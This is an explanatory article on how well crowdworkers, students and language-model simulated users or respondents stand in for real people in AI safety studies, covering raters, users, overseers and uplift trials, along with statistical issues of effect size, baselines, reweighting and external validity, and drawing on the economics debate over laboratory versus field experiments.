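# Are Simulated Users and Crowdworkers Valid Stand-ins for Real People in AI Safety Studies?

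## Who takes part in AI safety studies, and whom they stand for

AI safety studies often draw conclusions about one group of people by observing another. An airline, for example, might want to know whether an AI agent can take over its bookings without harming customers. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) hired 451 workers through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies, and had them play customers of an airline and an online shop. One task was to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, though the worker had no trip to make. The worker read the task and some rules for the role in a side panel, typed messages to the agent one at a time, entered a stop command when the business seemed finished, and then answered a survey about the agent's performance.

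In the original version of this test, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the customer is played by a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of writing to produce text in reply to text. In one of the shop tasks, the model's prompt, the text it is given, begins "You are Mei Davis in 80217". It instructs the model to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair, and describes Mei as in debt, sad and very brief. The agent never sees these lines. The model writes Mei's first message and keeps replying to the agent until it produces a stop signal. A program then checks whether the shop's database is in the one state that the instructions allow, and whether the agent's messages contained the facts Mei asked for. Researchers still use simulated customers like this to test agents, and now also to train them. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026)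 describes 80 shop tasks for training, each with a language model as the customer.

Both the Prolific worker and the language model are stand-ins, because a researcher studies them in place of the people the conclusion is about. Those people, here the airline's real customers, are the target population. A language model that plays the human side of a conversation is a simulated user. One that answers a survey, an experiment or a rating task as if it were a person is a simulated respondent. Simulated respondents have many other names in the literature, and *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) lists "silicon samples", "simulated participants" and "synthetic AI participants", among others. Either kind of stand-in may work from a persona prompt, which describes the person the model should act as. The lines about Mei Davis are a short persona prompt.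 Zhou and colleagues also tried a prompt about manner, with instructions to reveal information gradually, vary tone and express uncertainty.

### Four roles

People fill four roles in safety studies, and each role has its own target population.

| Role | Target population | Usual stand-in | Typical study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater of answers | People who will use the model or live with its answers | Crowdworkers, simulated respondents | Choosing the better of two answers |
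| User of a system | Customers, patients and other users after release | Crowdworkers in role play, simulated users | Conversation about a scripted task |
| Overseer of a system | Experts who must check work that is hard to verify | Non-experts, language models | "Sandwiching" experiment |
| Novice who might misuse a system | Untrained people who intend harm | Students and other volunteers, company staff | Uplift trial |

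Raters have the most direct influence on how a model behaves. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), a worker sees two answers from the model and picks the more helpful and honest one. In a second version of the task, the worker tries to provoke bad behaviour and picks the more harmful answer. The developers then train a second model to predict these choices. It gives every answer a score, and the gap between two scores determines the predicted odds that a rater would prefer one to the other. Finally, the developers adjust the assistant so that its answers earn high scores. The raters' preferences therefore shape the answers that every later user gets. The developers mostly let workers apply their own idea of "helpful" and "harmful", and did not expect them to do much fact-checking.

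The raters came from Amazon Mechanical Turk and from Upwork, a freelancing site. Mechanical Turk, as *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (2022) explains, is a marketplace where a requester hires remote workers for small jobs such as answering a questionnaire or labelling data. People who take paid tasks on a platform like this or Prolific are crowdworkers. (Upwork makes it easy to pay by the hour instead, and the developers thought this brought better work.)

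The second role is the user. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to decide what to do about a medical problem. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios. In one, the participant plays a 20-year-old student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the illnesses that might explain the symptoms. Some could consult one of three language models.

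This randomized experiment randomly assigned each participant to a particular language model or to none. The groups should therefore be alike on average in age, medical knowledge and everything else, so a clear difference in their answers is evidence that the model made the difference. The control group had no language model but could use whatever they would normally use at home, such as an internet search.

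The participants in this study stand in for patients, even though they are real people and the researchers balanced each group to resemble the British population. A Prolific worker who reads about a headache is not in pain or frightened, and already has the relevant symptoms written out in sentences. A human participant can be a stand-in by being a different sort of person from the target population, or by being the right sort of person in a made-up situation. Bean and colleagues' participants are mainly the second sort. The researchers later also ran a version with a language model as the patient, so the model stood in for a worker who was already standing in for someone ill.

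Overseers are harder to identify, because those of greatest interest are future experts who will have to judge the work of systems that know more than they do. Sandwiching, which *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) develops into a research programme, studies a similar situation today. The researchers pick a task on which the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts understand what they want but lack the knowledge to do the task or check it reliably. They try to get good work out of the model with some method of supervision, such as questioning it at length. Experts take part only at the end, when they compare the result with what the model does under their own careful supervision. If the non-experts' result comes close, the method of supervision has made up for their missing knowledge. *Steering LLMs via Scalable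 Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the design to people who ask a model for software in plain language and cannot tell from the code whether they got what they meant. In both papers, laypeople stand for future experts only in knowing less than the model they supervise.

The fourth role is the novice who might use a model to do harm. The usual study is an uplift trial, a randomized experiment that measures how much more people can do with an AI system than without it. For Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked on biology tasks for eight weeks. Half had language models and the internet, and the control group had the internet alone. The researchers blocked email and messaging in both groups, since the person they had in mind works without expert help. (Readers should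 check what a given author means by "uplift". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that OpenAI has used the word for the improvement from one model version to the next, which involves no human participants.)

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists automated tests and attempts by experts to extract dangerous help as the main alternatives to uplift trials for assessing misuse, and argues that each method builds in its own assumptions about who the attacker is. In an uplift trial, those assumptions enter when the researchers recruit participants. Hong and colleagues advertised at Boston universities, on social media, on recruitment platforms and at community events, and four in five of their participants were undergraduates. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026)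 classed people as biology novices based on their own account of their background, and divided them into ten people from fields such as English and philosophy and 47 with a scientific or technical background who could program. Both groups are novices in biology, but they would make rather different attackers.

Nearly all of these participants form convenience samples, meaning that researchers recruited people they could reach rather than drawing them at random from the target population. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners about 16 uplift studies and found that most had recruited this way, through partner organizations, social media or direct approaches. Random assignment does not fix this, because it only determines which of the people who signed up get the AI system. Even a flawless randomized experiment on Boston undergraduates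 may produce findings that do not hold for other people. Whether findings hold beyond the people studied is called external validity, and the answer can differ between a success rate and the change in that rate caused by AI access.

### Why researchers use stand-ins

Cost is the most obvious reason to use simulated users. Yao and colleagues' simulated customer cost $0.23 per retail task, at 2024 prices. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25 for at most two scenarios. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, and the participant fee doesn't cover the work of recruiting people, replacing those who hit a technical fault, and checking that they took the job seriously. Long studies cost far more. Hong and colleagues' trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions, so each participant could be paid for up to 156 hours.

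Speed matters at least as much as cost to people who propose replacing human participants with language models. *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 16 such proposals, 13 of them papers or reports and three commercial products. Fourteen gave speed or scale as a reason, and eight gave cost. Recruiting people can indeed be slow. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play shop customers, aiming for about 40 in each group. Prolific had too few Nigerians, so the researchers asked participants there to bring in others. The study recruited only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English aged 55 and over.

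A simulated user can also repeat a conversation without remembering earlier attempts, whereas a person who has played Mei Davis once knows how the conversation goes. The language model gets the same instructions each time but words the request a little differently, so a researcher can see whether an agent that succeeded once will succeed again. Yao and colleagues used this to measure the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task. If the agent succeeds in *c* of *n* attempts, they estimate this chance by dividing the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from the *c* successes by the number of ways to choose *k* from all *n*. An agent with six successes in eight attempts succeeds 75% of the time, but its estimated chance of succeeding twice in two attempts is 15/28, or about 54%. When building the test, the researchers also ran each of the 115 shop tasks more than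 40 times, over 4,600 conversations in all, to find ambiguous instructions.

Researchers use some stand-ins to protect people from harm. No ethics board would let them randomly assign people with a possible brain haemorrhage to consult either a doctor or a chatbot. Bean and colleagues chose written scenarios to limit the risk to participants, and accepted that this removed the urgency and stress of real illness. They suggest moving to more realistic conditions once models do well on the scenarios. Six of the proposals in Agnew and colleagues' review cite protecting participants as a reason to use language models, and one gives the example of experiments on what to say to a suicidal person.

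Studies of misuse have to use stand-ins because researchers cannot recruit real would-be bioterrorists. Seven of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed concerned what an attacker might do with a model, and one practitioner called the participants in a cybersecurity study "proxy attackers". Every kind of stand-in differs from real attackers in some way. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) assumes that most such studies will use college students, who tend to be motivated and already familiar with AI systems. Secrecy can limit the choice of participants further. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, organizations sometimes use their own employees or admit only people with a security clearance. An AI company's staff may be more technically skilled than many attackers, and people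 with a clearance may know much more about the subject.

In eight of the proposals that Agnew and colleagues reviewed, the hope is to include a wider range of people. For example, a researcher who cannot find 40 older speakers of a dialect could write 40 persona prompts instead. Whether a model can represent such people is an empirical question. Even if it can, Agnew and colleagues object that replacing participants takes away some of their power over a technology. Real participants can complain, refuse, withhold their data or report what they saw, and a simulated participant does none of this on their behalf. This objection is strongest when participants act as raters, because their judgements shape the system that everyone else will use. It hardly applies to misuse studies, since no one wants people who would misuse the technology to have a say in it.

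## Deciding what has to carry over to the real population

Whether the Boston undergraduates in Hong and colleagues' trial are valid stand-ins for attackers depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw. If a language model helps them with laboratory work, then it can help at least some people who have little experience. But the same eight weeks of data are only weak evidence about how often an attacker working alone and in secret would succeed.

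People who design psychological and educational tests have long treated validity as a property of how a score is interpreted or used, not of the test itself. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies this idea to tests of machine-learning models. A researcher starts by writing down the intended inference and the conditions under which it would hold. The first version is usually too broad, so the researcher has to narrow it, often more than once.

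### Five kinds of claim

Most of the conclusions that safety researchers draw from stand-ins are of five kinds.

| Claim | Safety example | What the stand-in has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Level | The share of patients who stay at home with a dangerous headache after consulting a chatbot | How often this happens in the target population |
| Direction of an effect | Whether access to a model makes untrained people more likely to complete a hazardous laboratory task | Whether there is a change, and which way it goes |
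| Size of an effect | How many more errors overseers catch when they have an AI assistant | The amount of change |
| Ranking of systems | Which of two airline agents makes fewer wrong bookings | The order of the systems |
| Prediction about one individual | Whether a particular user would stop taking a medicine on a chatbot's advice | That person's own answer or action |

A level is hard to estimate with a stand-in because almost any difference between the stand-in and the target population can bias it. An effect is the difference between two levels, so an error that shifts both by the same amount cancels out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that crowdworkers choose the right course of action 60% of the time without a chatbot and 70% with one, while real patients do so 40% and 50% of the time. The crowdworkers' levels are 20 points too high in both conditions, but they still give the correct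 effect of 10 points.

Errors don't always cancel, and a stand-in whose answers look realistic can badly misestimate the difference between conditions. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested this on an experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries and 11 ways of changing attitudes and behaviour on climate change. They had three language models answer in place of each participant, using that person's profile, and compared the models with two ordinary regressions. On a 0 to 100 scale, the models missed individual answers by 24 to 26 points on average, hardly worse than the regressions' 23 to 24. But the models missed the average effects by about 9 points, roughly twice the regressions' error.

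Li and Ji then looked for the prompt that best reproduced the control group's answers, as a careful user of such models might. With that prompt, the estimates of the effects became less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. In the worst case, the error rose from 8.4 points to 44.2. All three models were small and newer systems have overtaken them, so these figures may not hold today. But the problem of scale will remain, because an error that looks minor next to a whole answer can be larger than the effect under study.

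Claiming only the direction of an effect is more modest than claiming its size, but it still assumes that the effect exists. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews how researchers try to show that simulated respondents match people. The largest comparison of effect directions in the review covers 156 published experiments. Language models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects, depending on the model. They also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. A researcher who used such a model to test whether a warning label changes behaviour could therefore expect a significant result whether or not a study of people would find one.

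Getting the size of an effect right is harder still. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024; since updated with Claude Opus 5.5) ran five published experiments on more than 1,000 American adults and on a simulated version of each person. Simulations given only a person's demographic details overstated the effects by a median factor of 8.2, and those also given a two-hour interview and survey answers overstated them by a factor of 4.9. The effects from the better-informed simulations still had a correlation of 0.92 with the human ones, so large and small effects came out in roughly the right order, at least across five experiments. But planning a trial also requires the size of the effect, because the number of participants needed rises with its inverse square. Someone who trusted an effect 4.9 times too large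 would recruit about a twenty-fourth of the people required.

To claim that two effects agree in size, a researcher also has to set a margin for how much they can differ. If the human effect is small and the margin is wide, almost any prediction will pass. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, reanalysed GPT-4's predictions for 156 comparisons from a collection of survey experiments. In a standard equivalence test, 58 of the predictions matched the human effect to within 0.2 standard deviations. For 42 of those 58, a prediction of no effect would also have passed.

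Researchers can tell from the human data in advance when this will happen. A prediction of zero passes whenever the size of the human effect, plus 1.645 times its standard error, is below the margin. In one experiment for which Shao and colleagues ran new simulations, people read how many Americans want action on global warming. Their intention to speak out about it changed by 0.007 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.028. The sum is 0.053 and the margin was 0.10, so the test was easy to pass, and two models passed it with effects in the wrong direction. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also passed. The message was meant to correct beliefs about what other Americans think, but it moved those beliefs by only 0.065 standard deviations in Claude Sonnet 5.5's simulation, compared with 0.351 in people.

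This is a particular worry in safety work, where a researcher may hope to show that a product does no harm, because a stand-in that responds to nothing will always support that conclusion. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) is optimistic about replacing many human answers with simulated ones, but it excludes safety-critical claims of equivalence unless someone has validated them independently on people.

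Rankings can tolerate more error. An error that hurts all the systems equally doesn't change their order, and the sizes of the gaps don't matter. But a ranking can be wrong when the systems differ in how they handle something that stand-ins do differently from real users. For example, one airline agent might ask for missing details while another guesses them. If simulated customers put everything in their first message, the guessing agent would look just as accurate and somewhat quicker. Real customers forget to mention details such as the return date, so they would prefer the agent that asks.

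How much a wrong ranking matters depends on how the ranking is used. Hullman and colleagues distinguish confirmatory research, which tests a hypothesis, from exploratory work, which helps decide what to test. If a researcher uses a simulation to pick three promising warning messages out of 50 and then tests those three on people, a poor choice wastes a study. If the company puts the top message straight into its product, nobody will find out that the message was a poor choice until users have seen it.

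A stand-in can get a group's average right without predicting what each person will do. It can also predict nearly everyone correctly and still get the overall level of a behavior wrong. Suppose each of 1,000 users has a 10% chance of following a piece of dangerous advice. The best guess about any one of them is that they will ignore it, and that guess will be right about 900 times. But adding up the guesses gives zero people following the advice, when about 100 will. Park and colleagues saw a milder version of this in their best-informed prompted simulations, which predicted individuals fairly well but gave answers that varied only 87% as much as the real participants' answers. Missing that variation is a problem in safety studies, which are often about people at the extremes.

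### The self-consistency baseline

Anyone who tests predictions about individuals needs to know how accurate a prediction could be. The limit is below perfect agreement because people sometimes answer the same question differently when they misread it, waver between two options or change their minds. A self-consistency baseline measures this by asking the same people the same questions twice and recording how often their answers match.

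Park and colleagues measured how consistently people answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. When participants retook it after two weeks, they gave the same answer as before 79.5% of the time. The best prompted simulation, which had both the interview and the survey answers, matched people's original answers 72.8% of the time. That is about 27 points below perfect agreement, but less than 7 points below participants' agreement with their own earlier answers.

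Researchers sometimes divide a simulation's accuracy by the baseline and report that the simulation is, for example, 92% as accurate as the person. This ratio makes weak simulations look better than they are. A simulation given only demographic details matched 60.4% of answers, which is 76% of the baseline, but predicting the sample's most common answer for everyone would have matched 59.3%. Measured from 59.3%, the demographic simulation covered about 5% of the distance to the baseline, and the best prompted simulation covered about two thirds.

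The baseline depends on the task, so a researcher can't take it from another study. Park and colleagues also had participants play games for real money, and put everyone's choices on a scale from 0 to 1. When participants played again, their choices differed from their first ones by 0.21 on average. The prompted simulations were off by 0.27 to 0.29, and guessing the group's average was off by 0.28. Detailed information about a person made the survey predictions much better but didn't improve the game predictions.

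A simulation can legitimately score above the baseline. For example, if a hypothetical rater chooses the cautious one of two answers 90% of the time and the bold one the other 10%, at random, two of the rater's own judgements will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A simulation that always predicts "cautious" will be right 90% of the time, because it matches the rater's usual preference without the random variation. A score above the baseline is still a reason to check that the answers didn't leak into the simulation's prompt.

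### People, treatments, outcomes and settings

Researchers also have to state where a claim should hold. The usual list of what can differ between a study and the world comes from a 2002 textbook by William Shadish, Thomas Cook and Donald Campbell, which divides external validity into variation in people, treatments, outcomes and settings. In *Elements of External Validity*, Egami and Hartman (2023) turn these four dimensions into a formal framework. They observe that few empirical studies explicitly analyze external validity, despite the concept's long history.

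Bean and colleagues' medical study, with its balanced British sample, represents real people fairly well. It is weaker on the other three dimensions, which a better sample would not improve: a real patient may use a different language model, the outcome that matters is whether somebody actually calls an ambulance, and the illness in the study was imaginary.

A stand-in can be adequate on one outcome and useless on another in the same study. In the climate experiment that Li and Ji used, people's beliefs correlated only weakly (0.11) with what they did. The correlation was 0.39 in one model's simulated answers, and 0.75 when the prompt asked the model to reason from values to beliefs to behaviour. The simulated respondents acted on their opinions far more reliably than people do. Researchers who used such respondents in an oversight study could easily conclude that reviewers who distrust an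 AI system will check its work.

Findings also have to carry over to a later time. Munger (2019), in *Knowledge Decays*, uses the term "temporal validity" and argues that findings can go out of date quickly when their subject changes fast. Munger was writing about the internet and politics, but AI systems and people's habits in using them change faster. A trial of mid-2025 models with people who had rarely used a chatbot may be a poor guide to late 2026, even if its participants were ideal.

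*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends including these limits in the claim itself. Its template names the population, the task, the kind of AI access tested, the change in the outcome with a confidence interval, the comparison condition and the length of the study, then states that any wider conclusion needs more evidence. For Hong and colleagues' trial, the claim would be roughly that, among people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, access to both mid-2025 language models and the internet changed performance on certain biology tasks by a stated amount over eight weeks, compared with access to the internet alone. The shorter claim "AI gives novices uplift in biology" omits nearly all of these details.

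According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, claims that don't fit the template usually go further than the study allows. That seems right for trials, although nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves studies. The template needs some adapting for other claims. For example, a claim about a level has no comparison condition, and a claim about a ranking needs two named systems.

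### Reweighting a sample

Once the claim names a target population, a researcher can sometimes correct for a sample that doesn't resemble it. The mismatch matters for an effect only if the sample and the population differ in a moderator, a trait of the person or setting that changes the effect's size or direction. If graduates are better at every task but gain no more from an AI assistant than anyone else, a sample with too many graduates will overstate average performance but still give the right estimate of the assistant's effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* predicts that the strongest moderators of AI's effects will be familiarity with AI and expertise in the subject, and recommends measuring both before random assignment. Economists have studied the role of expertise by comparing students with professionals.

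The correction divides people into groups by moderator, takes the effect in each group from the study, and averages these effects using each group's share of the target population:

effect in target = sum over groups of (group's share of target × effect in group)

Suppose an aid that highlights doubtful steps in an AI system's work raises the accuracy of novice judges by 10 percentage points and does nothing for trained ones. In a study where 80% of participants are novices, the average effect is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 points. If only 10% of the people who will actually use the aid are novices, the average effect for them is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 point. A developer who relied on the study would overestimate the aid's benefit by 7 points, even though the study's result was correct for its own participants.

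The effect can also reverse in the target population. If the highlighting distracted trained judges and lowered their accuracy by 2 points, the same study would show a gain of 7.6 points, but the aid would lower the target population's accuracy by 0.8 points.

The formula works only if the researcher has measured the moderators. If nobody asked the participants whether they had any training, the study gives a single figure, +8, and the researcher can't separate the 10 from the 0. Reweighting by age and sex, which most studies do record, helps only to the extent that they correlate with training. The researcher also needs to know each group's share of the target population. An airline can find out how many of its customers are over 70, but nobody knows what fraction of would-be attackers can program.

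The other condition is that the sample includes every group that matters. If the invented study had no trained judges, it would show +10, and the effect in the target would be 0.1 × 10 plus 0.9 times an unknown number. Reweighting can't recover that number, and adding another thousand novices would only make the estimate of 10 more precise. The researcher can at best assume a range for the effect on trained judges. If that range is −5 to +10 points, the effect in the target lies between −3.5 and +10, so even its direction is unknown.

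A few trained judges are better than none, but the corrected estimate then depends heavily on them. With 20 among 100 participants, nine tenths of the estimate comes from those 20 people. It is about as precise as an estimate from 25 people in the target population, assuming that results vary equally within the two groups. Researchers who already know that the target population is mostly experts will usually do better to recruit more experts than to correct for the shortage later.

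The missing-group problem is harder for settings, because everyone in a study usually shares the same setting. *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong, 2026) uses experiments on small loans in six countries to predict the effect of such loans in Bosnia, where interest rates, loan sizes and promotion were different. The model has nine terms for features of the setting, but six countries allow at most five independent comparisons. At least four combinations of those terms therefore remain undetermined, however many households take part in each country.

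Their smallest numerical example is easy to adapt to a study of oversight. Suppose one experiment tests an aid on crowdworkers doing short tasks, another tests it on experts doing long tasks, and the aid helps the experts by 12 points more. Expertise, task length or both might explain the difference. If the two contributions are additive, and the researcher assumes that neither exceeds 10 points in either direction, then on short tasks the aid helps experts 2 to 10 points more than it helps crowdworkers. A small third study of experts on short tasks could narrow that range, whereas doubling the size of the first two would not.

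## What economists learned from testing students against professionals

Experimental economics grew out of classroom demonstrations, and most of its participants are still undergraduates. Economists have argued for two decades over whether that matters, and some have compared students with working professionals on the same task.

Much of the argument concerns games that measure generosity. In the dictator game, a player receives perhaps $10 and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say. Usually more than 60% of players give something, and the average gift is about a fifth of the money. In the gift exchange game, a buyer offers a price and the seller then chooses the quality of the goods. Better goods cost the seller more, but sellers usually reward a generous price with higher quality, even though the rules don't require it. Economists have used such results to argue that fairness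 matters in ordinary markets.

### The case against the laboratory

Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?*, doubt that last step. They model a person who chooses an action *a* to maximize

U(a, v, n, s) = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v)

where W is the benefit to the person's wealth and M is the moral cost or benefit of the action. Both depend on the stakes, v. The moral part also depends on the strength of the social norm against the action (n) and on how closely other people are watching (s). In a laboratory, an experimenter records every choice and the sums are usually small. The model therefore predicts that people will be more generous there than in a market with high stakes and no observers.

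List had already tested this on sports card dealers. A card's value depends on small flaws that most buyers can't see. In the laboratory, dealers who received higher offers supplied better cards. List then sent buyers to approach dealers at a card show, where the dealers did not know they were in an experiment. When a dealer there had no reputation to protect, there was little statistical relationship between price and quality. Both experiments used real dealers, so recruiting the right people for the laboratory would not have been enough to predict what happened at the show.

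People can also be less generous when the experimenter can't tell what each of them chose. In one dictator game that Levitt and List cite, 22 of 48 players gave at least $3 of their $10 under ordinary conditions, but only 12 of 77 did when the experimenter couldn't tell who had given what. Two other experiments cast doubt on this result. The evidence on stakes is also mixed. In one study, raising the sum from $10 to $100 cut the median share given from 40% to 20%, but in another, players gave about the same share of $40 as of $10.

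Levitt and List also suspect that people who volunteer for experiments are unusually cooperative. Dealers who turned down the laboratory invitation were less generous at the card show than those who accepted it, but too few had declined for the difference to be statistically significant.

Finally, the experimenter decides what participants can do and for how long. In the dictator game, a player can usually give money to another player but not take any. When the rules allow both, players give little. In a study of real work, people who received a gift from their employer worked harder for the first few hours but not after that. Studies of people overseeing AI systems can have both limitations. A participant who can only approve or reject an AI system's work can't ask a colleague, as a reviewer in a company might, and a one-hour session won't show whether attention fades over several weeks.

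### The replies

Falk and Heckman (2009), in *Lab Experiments Are a Major Source of Knowledge in the Social Sciences*, argue that experiments should be judged by how well they isolate the effect of one cause, not by how realistic they are. Isolating a cause is hard in a real workplace. If well-paid employees work harder, they may be grateful, they may want to protect their reputation, or better workers may have chosen the better-paid jobs. In a laboratory, the researcher can assign roles at random, rule out future dealings and observe effort directly.

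Falk and Heckman write the outcome as Y = f(X₁, …, Xₙ), where X₁ is the cause under study and the other terms are everything else that affects the outcome, including the participants' traits and the rules of the market. Unless X₁'s contribution is just added to that of the other causes, its effect depends on their values. Those values differ between an experiment with undergraduates and one at a sports-card show, and an economist studying hospital pay can't assume that the card-show results apply better.

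Most economic models also make predictions that don't depend on who the participants are, so a prediction that fails among students counts against the model. The economist Colin Camerer goes further in a reply that Kessler and Vesterlund (2015) discuss in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*. He separates a scientific view, on which experiments are meant to find general principles, from a policy view, on which they are meant to predict what will happen in a particular place. On the scientific view, it doesn't matter whether a result holds in a particular market. Kessler and Vesterlund object that a general principle has to hold somewhere outside the laboratory.

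Camerer's distinction does little to reassure safety researchers, because they mostly make claims of the policy kind, such as whether a certain chatbot will mislead its users. Cason and Wu (2018) draw a similar distinction in *Subject Pools and Deception in Agricultural and Resource Economics Experiments*. They recommend students for testing theories, partly because differences between conditions are easier to detect in a group of similar people. They recommend people from the population of interest for evaluating a policy or measuring that population's preferences.

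Some of Levitt and List's worries look weaker after further tests. Falk and Heckman report that people still rewarded generosity in a gift exchange game when they played for the equivalent of three months' income. Falk, Meier and Zehnder (2013), in *Do Lab Experiments Misrepresent Social Preferences?*, compared students' donations outside the laboratory with their participation in experiments and found that more generous students were not more likely to take part.

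### How far a result may be generalized

Al-Ubaydli and List (2013), in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*, set out formally what it means to apply a result elsewhere. They describe each possible effect by three things: the starting value of the cause (x), its new value (x′) and all the other conditions (z). The effect is then

g(x, x′, z) = f(x′, z) − f(x, z)

A researcher starts with beliefs about this effect under many conditions, most of which the study won't cover. The results generalize to conditions the study didn't cover if they change the researcher's belief about the effect there. In Al-Ubaydli and List's example, a researcher wants to know whether raising a sales tax from 10% to 15% would increase revenue in a city with a mean income of $30,000, but can run the experiment only in cities with mean incomes of $20,000 and $35,000. Revenue rises at both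 income levels, so the researcher's confidence that it would rise in the $30,000 city goes from 50% to 60%.

How far beliefs should change depends on what the researcher is willing to assume. Under zero generalizability, the results are informative only about the study's own conditions. Local generalizability extends them to nearly identical conditions, which is reasonable if slight changes in conditions don't cause large changes in the effect. Global generalizability extends them to very different conditions, which requires the much stronger assumption that even large changes make little difference to the effect.

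Al-Ubaydli and List use this to argue for field experiments. They assume that economists mainly want to learn about settings that exist outside research. A field experiment takes place in such a setting, and the settings most similar to it are also natural. Under zero or local generalizability, a field experiment is therefore more useful than a laboratory experiment, whose results would apply only to other laboratories. Under global generalizability, neither method is clearly better.

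A field experiment's natural setting may still differ greatly from the setting a researcher cares about. A result from one card show applies to similar card shows, but an economist who studies hospitals needs global generalizability, whichever method produced the result. Similarly, a company that randomly shows a warning to some of its chatbot's users learns about those users, but perhaps very little about the experts who will oversee its later systems. Al-Ubaydli and List also accept that ethics, cost and practicality rule out many field experiments. Experiments that involve real misuse of a model are an obvious example.

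Their argument about volunteers is harder to answer. Random assignment doesn't make volunteers typical of everyone else, and they may be the people the treatment helps most. Suppose parents are more likely to enrol a child in Head Start, an American early-education programme, if they expect the child to benefit. If they are right, a randomized trial of the enrolled children will overstate how much the programme would help the others. If a trial of an AI assistant attracts enthusiasts, it could overstate the assistant's benefits for the same reason. Field experiments avoid this problem when people don't know they are taking part, because nobody can decline.

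### Directions and magnitudes

Kessler and Vesterlund think much of this debate is about the wrong question, because few experimenters expect an effect to be the same size outside the laboratory. Most only want to know its direction. The direction carries over only if increasing the cause keeps moving the outcome the same way and no difference between the laboratory and the target setting reverses the effect. Levitt and List largely agree, since they too expect laboratory experiments to be better at qualitative findings than at precise estimates.

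Fréchette (2014), in *Experimental Economics Across Subject Populations*, describes an experiment in which Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller gave students and a representative sample of adults the Allais paradox, a set of choices between lotteries in which many people contradict the standard theory of rational choice. Raising the imaginary prizes from at most 25 euros to millions increased the share of contradictory choices by 30.6 percentage points among students and by 28.2 points in the representative sample. But contradictory choices were about 15 points more common in the representative sample under every condition, so the student results gave a good estimate of the effect of larger prizes but understated how often adults in general contradict the theory.

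The direction of an effect sometimes reverses between the laboratory and the field. In an all-pay auction, all bidders pay their bids, even if they lose. Laboratory studies found that charities raise more money this way than by other methods. Field studies found that they raise less, because many potential donors stayed away. The laboratory studies had assumed that everyone would take part. Kessler and Vesterlund blame this incomplete model rather than the laboratory, and say they know of no evidence that the factors debated as threats to laboratory results, such as scrutiny, reverse an effect. Their defence of laboratory methods is fair, but a charity that acted on the laboratory result would still have raised less money.

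They also argue that a factor with no effect in a well-controlled laboratory is unlikely to have one in a more complicated setting. But Al-Ubaydli and List describe a study in which a laboratory experiment gave little support to the idea that people donate more after hearing about a large initial gift. When the same researchers announced such a gift in a fundraising drive among 3,000 supporters of the Sierra Club of Canada, it worked well. A laboratory study that finds no effect is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot feature is harmless.

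### Students and professionals on the same task

Fréchette (2015), in *Laboratory experiments*, collected 13 studies that compared students with professionals under standard laboratory procedures. In nine of them, the two groups responded similarly. The table lists six of the 13.

| Professionals | Task | How they compared with students |
|---|---|---|
| Construction bidders | Auction for an item of uncertain value | Both groups bid too much; average profits were similar |
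| Accountants and financial officers | Buying and selling a service of variable quality | No significant difference in price, quality or expected profit |
| Chief executives in Costa Rica | Sending money to a partner who may return some | Both groups sent money; the executives sent more |
| Public-affairs officers | Lobbying a decision-maker | Both reacted in the expected directions; the officers' messages were closer to theory |
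| Nurses | Contributing to a shared project that needs a minimum total | Nurses started far above the minimum and ended near it; students started near it and ended far below |
| Bank traders | Pricing options | With practice, students moved towards the theoretical price and traders moved away from it |

Professionals were not reliably more rational than students. According to Cason and Wu, professionals came closer to the theoretical prediction in only one of the four studies where the groups differed.

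Fréchette discusses two experiments with traders from the Chicago Board of Trade that support the same conclusion. In one, Michael Haigh and John List studied myopic loss aversion, in which people who dislike losses take fewer risks if they check their results often, because frequent checks reveal more losses. The traders showed more of it than the students did, although one might expect a career in trading to eliminate it.

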